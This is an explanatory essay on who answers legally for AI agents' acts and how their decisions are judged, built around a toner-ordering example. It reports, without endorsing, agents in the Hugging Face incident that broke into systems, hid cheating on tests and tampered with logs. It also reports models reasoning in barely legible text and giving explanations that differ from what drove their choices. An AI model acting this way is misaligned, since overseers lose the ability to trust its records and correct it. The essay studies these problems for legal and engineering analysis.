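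Whether a company is substantially certain may depend on how much of its activity a court considers. Suppose one test run in 1,000 leads to a break-in, and the runs are independent. Before any single run, the company can be 99.9% confident that nothing will happen. If it carries out 5,000 runs, the chance of at least one break-in is

1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup> ≈ 0.993.

The company is therefore almost certain that its testing programme will cause a break-in, but never expects the next run to cause one. Judges would have to decide whether to consider what the company expected from the whole programme or from a single run. The law on automated contracts has a similar problem when it requires that a user could not have expected "the action".

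Civil claims look more promising than criminal charges. Ohm, quoted in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), lists state negligence and product liability law, and federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices, as possible grounds, but predicts "a lot of confusing case law". Zweifel-Keegan mentions reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. On 29 September 2026, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

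### User, deployer or developer

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Senator Josh Hawley's plan for a bill that would make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, a position at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House. Hawley summed up the approach at the hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it." This attractive slogan leaves unclear who should pay when several companies may have contributed to the same harm.

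The user is usually the easiest to find. In the toner example, the user is the firm that gave the agent its task and limits, and the seller knows whom to bill. But users know little about how the model works and cannot retrain it. Making them pay for everything would be especially hard on people who use an agent for personal shopping.

The deployer is the business that sets up the agent and offers it to users. A firm that sets up an agent for itself is both deployer and user. The deployer controls the agent's tools, permissions and approvals, so it could have blocked orders on credit. But most deployers rely on someone else's model, so they usually cannot correct the model's faults themselves.

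The developer of the model can fix a fault for everyone at once. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that gaps in liability remain, particularly for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. But a developer may know nothing about the toner firm, its seller or the credit account, and could not have prevented a mistake caused entirely by a bad setting.

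The choice of who is liable can affect how much it costs to prevent a mistake. Suppose 10,000 firms use agents with the same model, and each has a 1% chance a year of buying 90 unwanted cartridges for $7,200. The expected annual loss is $72 per firm, or $720,000 in total. Each firm could prevent the mistake by adding a $50 check to its harness, for a total of $500,000, or the developer could train the model to read pack sizes properly for $100,000. If only the firms are liable, each will sensibly buy the check, and the developer will have little reason to pay for the training unless customers demand a better model. If the developer is liable, it will train the model because that is cheaper.

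The figures would favour the firms if the mistake came from one unusual form that only a few of them used. A rule that always held the user liable, or always the developer, would therefore get many cases wrong. Courts can divide liability by fault, but this takes time and evidence, and a large developer may use its contracts to shift the cost back to its customers.

Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. This would avoid some arguments about foreseeability and answer Matthias's concern about compensation, because the victim would not need to show that the company could have predicted the act. The victim would still have to prove that the agent caused the harm and find a defendant with enough money. Companies might also withhold useful agents if they had to pay for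 every accident, which is perhaps why Ohm limited the suggestion to the most serious harms.

### Registered agents and agents with assets

All these rules assume that the victim can find somebody to sue. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), consider ways to make this easier. One is to register agents and give each an identity that can be traced to a responsible person or company, much as a company register lets a supplier find out whom it is dealing with. Another is to give agents their own assets, from which victims could claim.

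Registration would help the seller that received the toner order. If the buyer's agent had to present a registered identity before ordering, the seller could check that the agent acted for a real firm. But people who want to cheat will not register, so registration would work only if marketplaces, banks and websites refused to deal with unregistered agents. That would also shut out harmless agents whose owners had not done the paperwork.

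It is also unclear what the registrar would register. Within four months, the toner agent could change its model and tools, run as 50 copies and create a temporary agent to collect quotes. One entry for the whole system would be simple but might give little information about the program that placed a given order. Adding an entry after every change could become unmanageable. Registering the owner as responsible for a set of credentials would avoid most of these problems, because the owner would answer for whatever used the credentials.

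If an agent has its own fund to pay for harm, the fund may protect the owner more than the victim, which is the problem Sartor saw in legal personality. Lawmakers could require a minimum fund or insurance, but the right amount would depend on the agent. A $2,000 fund would be generous for an agent that orders stationery and far too small for one that might break into a hospital's network. Insurers might price the risk better than lawmakers, since they would have to pay for their mistakes, but they have little past data on agents whose models change every few months. The owner should probably remain liable for anything above the fund, so that the fund guarantees victims some compensation without limiting what the owner owes.

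### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, would vary the rules for AI systems according to how much risk they pose and whether a person or organisation can answer for them. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes their "canine agentic framework", which borrows from medieval English law on animals. People then kept dogs for hunting and protection, regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and tried to eliminate wolves.

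| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives businesses legal advice. The city must correct mistakes and compensate victims | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed. People mostly tolerate it, though a creator who was malicious or extremely careless could be liable |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients. Regulators watch it more closely, and the hospital or manufacturer can be liable | Wolf: a future network of agents that earn money, write software and create more agents without meaningful oversight |

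The scheme has the advantage that it can be applied without deciding whether a system is intelligent, conscious or autonomous in Kant's sense. It also shows why liability alone is not enough for a wolf, which has no owner whom the threat of damages could influence.

The categories are hard to apply because risk depends on the deployment as well as the program, so a system can move between them. The toner agent counts as a Pomeranian when it can spend $2,000 on printer supplies, but the same model might count as a pit bull in a hospital. Someone would have to reclassify a system whenever its tools or permissions changed, ideally before the change caused any harm.

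The other factor, ownership, combines control over a system with accountability for it. Farrar describes the Hugging Face incident as an early version of the wolf problem, but the agents came from a well-known, wealthy company that was easy to locate. They were more like an escaped pit bull. A dog's owner normally remains responsible when the dog gets out, and it would be odd if losing control of an agent made its developer less liable. It is safer to classify a system as a wolf only after a search has failed to find anyone responsible for it.

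The medieval comparison is of little practical help with true wolves. Hunters could track and kill a wolf, but a program may have copies on computers in several countries. Anyone trying to eliminate it would need the cooperation of cloud companies, banks and foreign governments.

### What records can prove

Ferguson says that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will in practice need logs that nobody can alter, recording who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the system enforced. Such records could answer much of the question of who is accountable for the order of 100 cartridges, but each has gaps.

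| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate | The firm approved a $2,000 limit | How the model interpreted the rest of its task |
| Harness log | The agent submitted "10" on credit, and no person approved it | Why the model chose that number |
| The model's written reasoning | What the model wrote before it acted | Whether the text reflects what actually produced the choice |
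| Registered identity | Whose credentials the agent used | Whether an attacker had stolen them or tricked the agent |

Engineers can make a log hard to alter by chaining its entries together. Let *e<sub>i</sub>* be the *i*th entry and *H* a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes unpredictably if the text does. The system calculates

*h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*h<sub>i−1</sub>*, *e<sub>i</sub>*),

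so each code depends on all the earlier entries. If the firm deposits the latest code with an outsider every hour, it cannot later delete an embarrassing entry without producing a mismatch. The chain does not prove that the entries were true when the system wrote them, or that it recorded everything.

These limits are serious if the agent can influence its own records. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had spent days trying to hide their cheating on tests and had tried to interfere with logs. An agent should therefore have no permission to write to its log or switch it off. Even then, a log of tool calls doesn't show what the agent was trying to achieve.

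Researchers sometimes look for that in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this reasoning may be getting harder to interpret. At the same hearing, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and that people could not fully understand. Another model could perhaps learn to translate it, but Hobbhahn considered that solution brittle.

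Experiments can supply some of the information missing from the logs. Suppose engineers rerun the toner order 50 times with the original form, and the agent orders ten packs in six of the runs. When they print "sold in packs of 10" next to the quantity box and repeat the test, the agent never makes that mistake. This is fair evidence that the form's layout contributed to the mistake. The 12% error rate is also useful to the lawyers, because the firm or its vendor could have discovered it by testing the agent in advance. However, the engineers would need the same model version and notes, and even a perfect reconstruction would show only how likely the mistake was, not why the agent made it that day.

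When records are missing, the result may depend on who has to prove what. Moffatt's best evidence was a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada was better placed to show what the bereavement fare would have been, and when it produced nothing, the tribunal assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline. Under the EU's directive, a court can similarly order a manufacturer to disclose technical evidence and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that one is likely. A developer could then lose a case because nobody can explain what its model did, whereas Matthias thought the same ignorance would leave nobody responsible.

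## What counts as a rational decision

Even a full explanation of why the toner agent placed an order would not settle whether the order was sensible. AI researchers, lawyers and software engineers judge decisions by different standards, and one decision can meet some and fail others.

Suppose the firm needs a month's toner and its limit is still $2,000. Seller A charges $1,800 and is certain to deliver. Seller B charges $1,500 in advance but fails to deliver one time in ten. If B fails, it gives no refund, and the firm has to place a $2,000 emergency order with another seller, which brings its total spending to $3,500.

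### Expected utility

Desai and Riedl quote the standard AI definition of a rational agent, from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The agent should choose the action that it can expect to "maximize its performance measure", given whatever it has observed and its built-in knowledge.

Researchers usually make this precise with a utility function *U*, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. If action *a* leads to outcome *s* with probability *P*(*s* | *a*), its expected utility is

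EU(*a*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*s* | *a*) *U*(*s*),

and a rational agent picks the action with the highest total. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if they were following this formula. One condition is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

If the firm cares only about money, utility is simply minus the cost:

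EU(A) = −1,800

EU(B) = 0.9 × (−1,500) + 0.1 × (−3,500) = −1,700

The agent should therefore buy from B, which saves $100 on average. B remains the better choice as long as its chance of failing is below 15%.

But the firm presumably set a limit because overspending causes trouble beyond the money. If that trouble is as bad as losing another *k* dollars, B's expected cost rises to 1,700 + 0.1*k*, and A is better whenever *k* is more than $1,000. The mandate gives the limit but not *k*, so the agent has to guess. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that a model's own attitude to risk fills gaps like this one.

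### Limited time and computation

Comparing two sellers is easy, but comparing hundreds of sellers, delivery dates and likely price changes might take longer than the quotes stay open. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people and organisations rarely have enough information or computing power to find the best option. Because their rationality is bounded, they "satisfice", meaning they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that qualifies. If the toner agent would accept any seller certain to deliver for under $1,900, it would buy from A as soon as it found A, and might never get a quote from B.

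Satisficing leaves open how good a limited agent ought to be. In the 1990s Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed an answer called bounded optimality. Let *L<sub>M</sub>* be the set of programs that can run on a machine *M*, and let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the expected utility that program *l* achieves on that machine in environment *E*. The bounded-optimal program is

*l*\* = argmax<sub>*l* ∈ *L<sub>M</sub>*</sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*),

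or in words, the program that does best on the available hardware. This standard applies to whole programs instead of single decisions. A crude rule that sometimes picks the wrong seller could be bounded-optimal if every more careful program missed too many deadlines. Unfortunately, nobody can usually work out which program is best, so the definition is more useful as an ideal than as a test of a particular agent.

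An agent can often work out how much further investigation is worth. If it could find out for certain whether B would deliver this time, it would buy from B nine times in ten and from A otherwise, at an average cost of 0.9 × 1,500 + 0.1 × 1,800 = $1,530. Without this information, its lowest average cost is $1,700. Even a perfect forecast is therefore worth only $170, and the agent should not spend more than that on checking B's record.

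### Beliefs, desires and intentions

People also save effort by making up their minds. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that once we intend to do something, we stop weighing the alternatives and think about how to do it. AI researchers built this idea into belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. The toner agent's beliefs would include B's failure rate, its desires would include a well-stocked office, and buying from B would become an intention once the agent committed to it.

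Such an agent needs a rule for when to drop an intention. In 1991 Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three kinds of commitment. Suppose the agent intends to buy toner from B but has not yet ordered it.

| Commitment | The agent keeps an intention until | B goes out of business | The firm gives up printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying to order from B | Still orders |
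| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded or cannot succeed | Drops the intention | Still orders |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or it no longer has the goal | Drops the intention, because it gives up goals it believes impossible | Drops the intention |

Never reconsidering a plan seems foolish, but constantly reconsidering it is wasteful. David Kinny and Georgeff tested how often agents should reconsider, using a simulated grid where targets appeared and disappeared. "Bold" agents, which rarely reconsidered their plans, did better when the grid changed slowly, and "cautious" agents, which reconsidered often, did better when it changed quickly.

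A committed agent can also choose an option that doesn't maximise expected utility. Suppose the agent has settled on B and then learns that B's failure rate has risen to 30%. B's expected cost is now $1,500 + 0.3 × $2,000 = $2,100, so an agent that maximised expected utility would switch to A. A single-minded agent would still order from B, because B might deliver.

### What a reasonable person would do

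Lawyers compare an agent's conduct with that of a reasonable person in its position. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites the Restatement, which applies this test to an agent's understanding of its principal's objectives. A human agent must act loyally, within their authority, and with the care and competence normal for such work.

Buying from B would probably not be careless. In a 1947 opinion, the US judge Learned Hand suggested that omitting a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Choosing A is a precaution that costs an extra $300 and avoids a 10% chance of losing $2,000, an expected loss of $200. Hand's formula is for negligence, usually towards strangers, and courts do not treat reasonableness as pure arithmetic, but here it agrees with the expected-cost calculation.

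The order from B costs $1,500, which is within the agent's limit when it places the order. If B then fails, the agent has only $500 of its limit left and no authority to place the emergency order. The manager must either raise the limit or run out of toner. A human assistant who could easily reach the manager would probably mention this risk before ordering, since the expected saving is only $100.

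If the manager accepts the risk, buying from B is clearly proper. If the manager cannot be reached, two reasonable assistants might choose differently, and a court could accept both choices. The legal standard is therefore less precise than expected utility, but it lets a court consider why the firm set the limit. The agent's formula can account for that reason only if somebody supplies a value for *k*.

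### Meeting the specification

A software engineer would check the decision against a specification, so the exact wording matters. If the specification is "no single order may exceed $2,000", both sellers are acceptable. If it is "spending in a month must never exceed $2,000", only seller A is, because buying from B and then replacing the toner breaks the rule one time in ten, even though B saves $100 on average.

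In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue against averaging safety violations into an agent's overall reliability score. They treat violations as hard constraints instead, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average. They propose twelve measures of reliability, borrowing from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers set explicit limits on rare disasters.

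One of their measures is the consistency of an agent's results. Engineers run each of *T* tasks several times and calculate the share of successful runs, *p<sub>t</sub>*. Consistency is then

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (2*p<sub>t</sub>* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in half its runs on every task scores 0 for consistency, and one that succeeds in 90% scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, so consistency is useful only alongside a measure of success. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

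Tests can easily miss rare problems. If engineers simulated 20 orders from B, there would be a 12% chance (0.9<sup>20</sup>) that none of them failed. Formal verification avoids this by covering every case in a mathematical model of the system. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher developed ways to apply it to the choices of BDI agents. A program called a model checker works through all the combinations of beliefs and events that the model allows, and checks that a rule always holds, such as:

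*If the agent believes that a purchase could take the month's spending above $2,000, it does not choose that purchase.*

Dennis and Fisher verify what the agent chooses given its beliefs, because nobody can prove that a seller will deliver. This is sensible, but an agent that wrongly believes B never fails can buy from B and still obey the rule. A court might ask whether the agent, or the people who built it, should have checked B's record.

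The method also depends on engineers being able to read the agent's beliefs and plans in its program, which they cannot do with a language model. A firm could have a language model collect quotes and estimate failure rates, and have a small verified program pick the seller. The choice would then follow the rule, but the 10% estimate behind it could still be wrong.

### Whose knowledge counts

Some legal rules depend on what somebody actually knew or intended, so a comparison with a reasonable person may not be enough. If programs on both sides made a contract, it is unclear whose knowledge matters. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

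Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it with a program that Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had largely designed. The program based its prices on other orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, Boonen set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, the currency of the Ethereum network.

In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's orders, so the exchange ran short of orders. The exchange's software calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, so the software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

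Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake, so B2C2 should not be able to hold them to the trades. The majority considered whether, at any point between writing the program and the trades, Boonen knew or should have known that only somebody making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and had set out to exploit this. It found that he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 from unexpected events. The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. The trades stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

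One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. Mance would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. A strong clue was the email Boonen sent Quoine the morning after the trades, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and that people who use them do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

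The majority's approach relies on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. It is reasonable to look for the purpose of a fixed price in the mind of the person who fixed it, but no programmer chose the toner agent's response to a particular quote. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count when a non-deterministic system makes a contract with no human involved at the time.

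Suppose B's website offers the month's toner for $15 instead of $1,500. The toner agent writes in its log that this is probably an error and buys at once. The firm's engineers and the model's developer knew nothing about the price, so under the majority's test the firm might well be able to hold B to the sale. Under Sartor's approach, which lets courts attribute beliefs to programs, a court could treat the agent's knowledge as the firm's.

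In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also want courts to use a set of factors to treat some AI conduct as intentional, but only for particular legal purposes. They think this would achieve the practical aims of legal personality without making programs legal persons.

Ayres and Balkin describe AI programs as "risky agents" that lack intentions, and propose two ways for the law to deal with them without examining a program's mental state. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could judge the people who design and use it by an objective standard, such as reasonable care. For example, if a language model invents a list of someone's crimes, a court would consider whether the designers had chosen training data carefully, tested the model and added suitable filters, rather than whether the model lied.

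Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the law sometimes requires proof of a guilty mind in order to protect human freedom. People who feared punishment for honest mistakes might stop saying valuable things. A program has no such freedom to protect and does not hold back out of fear. Ayres and Balkin add that replacing a human agent with a program should not lower anyone's duty of care.

The approach works well for the $15 toner, since a court could ask whether a reasonable buyer would have noticed the error. That is close to Mance's test, and it does not require the agent to have left a revealing note in its log. The presumption of intention is harder to defend in criminal cases, where a company could be punished for intending something it had only been able to foresee. The argument about freedom is also weaker there, because the company's employees do have freedom to protect.

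### How consistent agents' choices are

By any of these standards, the choice between A and B should depend on price and reliability, not on which seller comes first in a list. Researchers have tested this mainly with abstract gambles and simulated shops.

An agent that chooses differently on different days can still be rational. *Do large language models rank moral values? (2026)* explains that a consistent decision-maker may have one fixed ranking and make occasional errors, or have several rankings and use different ones at different times. Researchers therefore usually look for systematic patterns over many trials.

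*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests transitivity by asking a model to compare every pair in a group of three options, then counting the share of groups in which the answers form a consistent ranking. An agent that fails this test can lose money. If the toner agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader could keep charging it a small fee to swap each option for the one it prefers.

Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks. All 12 reliably preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Their preferences were also highly transitive, with scores from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1 for several others. The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly inferior to one of the original two. It changed how strongly the models preferred one original portfolio to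 the other, though it should have made no difference. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Such shifts would mostly affect close decisions, such as the one between A and B. A useless quote from a third seller, at $1,900 with a risk of failure, might be enough to change the agent's choice.

All 12 models were averse to risk, but the strength of the aversion varied nearly fourfold. Two firms could therefore give the same mandate to agents with different models, and one agent might buy from A and the other from B. Buchanan and Foster also showed that they could train a chosen attitude to risk into a model. This could help a firm that knows what attitude it wants, though most firms would find it easier to write a clearer mandate.

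Those models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found that reasoning makes a big difference. It gave 20 models choices between gambles and compared their answers with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the highest expected payoff. Among the leading models, those trained to reason had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this agent, while the conversational ones had correlations below 0.5. Conversational models were also much more sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the question described gains or losses.

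Ge and colleagues also varied how they presented the evidence, sometimes stating the probabilities and sometimes showing a history of past results. For the toner agent, the first would be reading that B fails 10% of the time, and the second would be seeing a list of 20 orders, two of which never arrived. Conversational models changed their behaviour a lot between the two versions, and reasoning models only moderately. The study used just three basic pairs of gambles, so the exact correlations might not hold for ordinary purchases.

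Shopping experiments are closer to the toner agent's work. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and found that the newest models they tested almost always obeyed a budget. But when products were identical except for a small difference in price, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest about 9% of the time. A product's position on the page also had a large effect, which varied between models. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the two in the middle. Telling a model to ignore position did not help much, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

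People have such biases too, but theirs may be smaller. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior (2025)* reports over 80,000 trials with 17 models. Changing the order of products shifted people's choices by about 4 percentage points, and a persuasive nudge shifted them by about 10. The same kinds of changes shifted some of the models' choices by more than 90 points.

Sellers could profit from this. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of two matching products and raised that product's price until models chose it only half the time. For six such additions, models chose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to offset the addition ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If the strongest effect applied to toner, a seller could charge about $1,820 and still win half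 the time against an identical $1,500 offer.

Some of that premium may be rational, because a product with 10,000 previous customers may well be better than one with none. Buecheler and colleagues therefore also tested different wordings of the same information. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" earned one of the largest premiums over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", a preference that is hard to justify by any standard. Their tests mostly used older models such as GPT-4o, and newer reasoning models may be harder to influence.

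### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A firm could ask the toner agent why it chose B, and a court might want to use the answer as evidence that the choice was reasonable. The agent will probably give a sensible reason, but that may not be why it chose B.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reasons models gave with their behaviour. They asked four families of fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini, to choose between two options with four attributes each. In one set of problems the options were drugs, which differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients stuck to the treatment. Each attribute was low, medium or high, and neither option was better on everything. The model picked an option and named the attribute that had mattered most.

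Freedman and Toni then used hundreds of these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. If *d<sub>f</sub>* is the first option's advantage on attribute *f*, and *β<sub>f</sub>* is the weight of that attribute, the probability *p* of choosing the first option follows

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *β<sub>f</sub>* *d<sub>f</sub>*.

The likely driver of a choice is the attribute that contributes most towards the formula's prediction. The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices correctly, so the models' choices were far from random. But the attribute a model named matched the likely driver only 61.0% of the time.

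Part of the mismatch comes from close calls, where two attributes mattered almost equally. Disagreement was 42% in the closest quarter of cases and 11% in the clearest quarter. The formula could also be wrong about which attribute drove a choice, so Freedman and Toni checked 314 cases in which it disagreed with the model. Removing the information about the attribute the formula picked out changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The formula was often a better guide to the models' choices than their own explanations, though far from perfect.

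Asking a model for a reason can also change its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable (2026)* gives this as one reason to doubt models' explanations of themselves. It also warns against judging an explanation from a single run, since the same model may answer differently next time. In Ge and colleagues' gambles, models that had to give a one-sentence reason usually came closer to the highest expected payoff than models that gave none. An agent that has to explain its purchases may therefore choose better, even if its explanations are unreliable.

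The firm could test what influences the toner agent's choices by rerunning the decision with B's failure rate at 5%, 10% and 20%, and with the sellers listed in both orders. If the agent cites B's reliability but buys from B at every failure rate, reliability probably had little effect on its choice.

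## Unpredictable behaviour when many agents interact

Even if a firm knew exactly how its toner agent responds to any list of quotes, it might not be able to predict what the agent will pay next month, because the price also depends on the sellers' programs and other buyers' agents, which all respond to one another. Surprises can come from an agent's own choice, from the order in which agents meet, or from a joint effect that no agent intended.

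An agent's own choice is the easiest of these to study. A language-model agent given the same two quotes may pick Hartley on Monday and another seller on Tuesday. The firm can measure how often the choice changes by rerunning the decision.

The order in which requests arrive can change the outcome even if every agent follows a fixed rule. Suppose Hartley has ten cartridges left at $80 each and will charge $95 each for the next delivery. Two firms' agents each try to buy ten. The firm whose request arrives first saves $150, and network delays may determine which firm that is.

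As an example of a joint effect, suppose 100 offices each use ten cartridges a month and one supplier makes 1,000 a month. One month it makes only 900, so each office gets nine. Each office has an agent that orders 20% more than last time if the last order did not arrive in full. The next month each agent orders 12, the supplier is back to making 1,000, and each office gets ten. Ten is all an office needs, but it is less than the agent ordered, so the agents increase their orders again. By the twelfth month each agent is ordering 74 cartridges to get ten.

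Nothing in this last example is random, so anyone who knew all the rules could work out the result in advance. But each firm knows only its own agent's rule, which looks sensible. Agents that based their orders on the stock in the cupboard would avoid the problem. After the first month, each would be one cartridge short, so it would order 11 and keep ordering 11.

### Random meetings with a certain result

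Agents that interact freely can still produce a predictable result. Nowostawski and Purvis describe a system of *n* agents, named 2 to *n* + 1, that meet at random. When two agents meet and one's name is a multiple of the other's, the agent with the larger number removes itself. After enough random meetings, only the agents named with prime numbers remain.

With nine agents, named 2 to 10, the system might develop in either of these ways:

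- 4 meets 2 and leaves. Then 9 meets 3, 10 meets 2, 6 meets 3 and 8 meets 2.
- 8 meets 4 and leaves. Then 10 meets 5, 6 meets 2, 4 meets 2 and 9 meets 3.

Both runs end with the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, and so does every other run that goes on long enough. A prime never leaves, because no other agent's name divides it. Every other number has a prime divisor in the group, and sooner or later the two will meet. Only the order in which the numbers leave and the time this takes are uncertain. If 9 is the last non-prime, five agents remain and can form ten pairs. Only one of those pairs removes 9, so if all pairs are equally likely, removing it takes ten more meetings on average.

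Nowostawski and Purvis also assume that the agents can choose whether to follow the rule. That freedom has to be quite limited. If agent 9 ignored the rule half the time, the average wait would double to 20 meetings, but if it always ignored the rule, the system would never produce a correct list.

They thought it would be harder to find rules for free agents that calculate a factorial (the product of all the whole numbers up to a given number), and concluded that designers sometimes have to restrict autonomy to get a stable result. This may be too pessimistic. If agents merged into their product whenever they met, 2, 3 and 4 would produce 24 in any order. But an agent that failed to merge would do more damage than one that failed to leave the prime system. If 4 never merged, the factorial system would end with 6 and 4, while the prime system would have only one wrong entry in its list.

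### The Flash Crash

Trading programs usually affect one another, because each trade changes the price for the next one. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The two federal agencies that regulate securities and futures published a joint report on this "Flash Crash" that September.

According to their report, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts very briefly, bought many of the fund's contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

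A simplified model shows how the rule could run out of control. Let *V<sub>t</sub>* be the volume in minute *t*, and let *B* be the volume from everyone else's ordinary trading. If each contract that the program sells changes hands another *k* times within the minute, then

*V*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *B* + 0.09(1 + *k*)*V<sub>t</sub>*.

If *k* is 5, the volume settles at a little over twice *B*, but if *k* is 11 or more, the volume keeps growing because the multiplier is above 1. The programmer who chose 9% could not have known *k*, because it depended on other people's programs.

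In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The contract lost over 5% of its value in four and a half minutes. Then the futures exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, over 20,000 trades in individual securities went through at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values shortly before, some at a penny and others at $100,000, and the exchanges cancelled these trades.

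The cause is still disputed. The operator of the futures exchange did not accept that the fund's program had set off the crash. Navinder Sarao, a trader near London, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them. But nobody has suggested that the fund wanted to sell its contracts into a collapsing market, and the program seems to have done what its designers specified.

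### Programs that learned to keep prices high

The Flash Crash lasted minutes and hurt many of the traders involved, but pricing programs can settle into a lasting pattern that benefits their owners and hurts customers. The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), which simulated two sellers of similar but not identical products. Each seller used a program that chose among 15 prices in every period, and each unit cost 1 to make. Two sellers who each maximized their own profit for a single period would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92.

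The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program remembers only the two prices from the previous period, which can form 15 × 15 = 225 combinations, or states. It keeps a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for charging price *a* in state *s*, so it has 3,375 scores to learn. After each period it updates one of them:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*π* + *δ* max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

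Here *π* is the profit the program has just made, *s*′ is the new state, *α* is the speed of learning, and *δ* is the weight given to future profit. In a typical run *α* was 0.15 and *δ* was 0.95. If the old score were 6.00, the profit 0.30 and the best score in the new state 6.20, the new score would be 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20) ≈ 6.03. The program picks prices at random at first, but over time it increasingly picks the price with the highest score.

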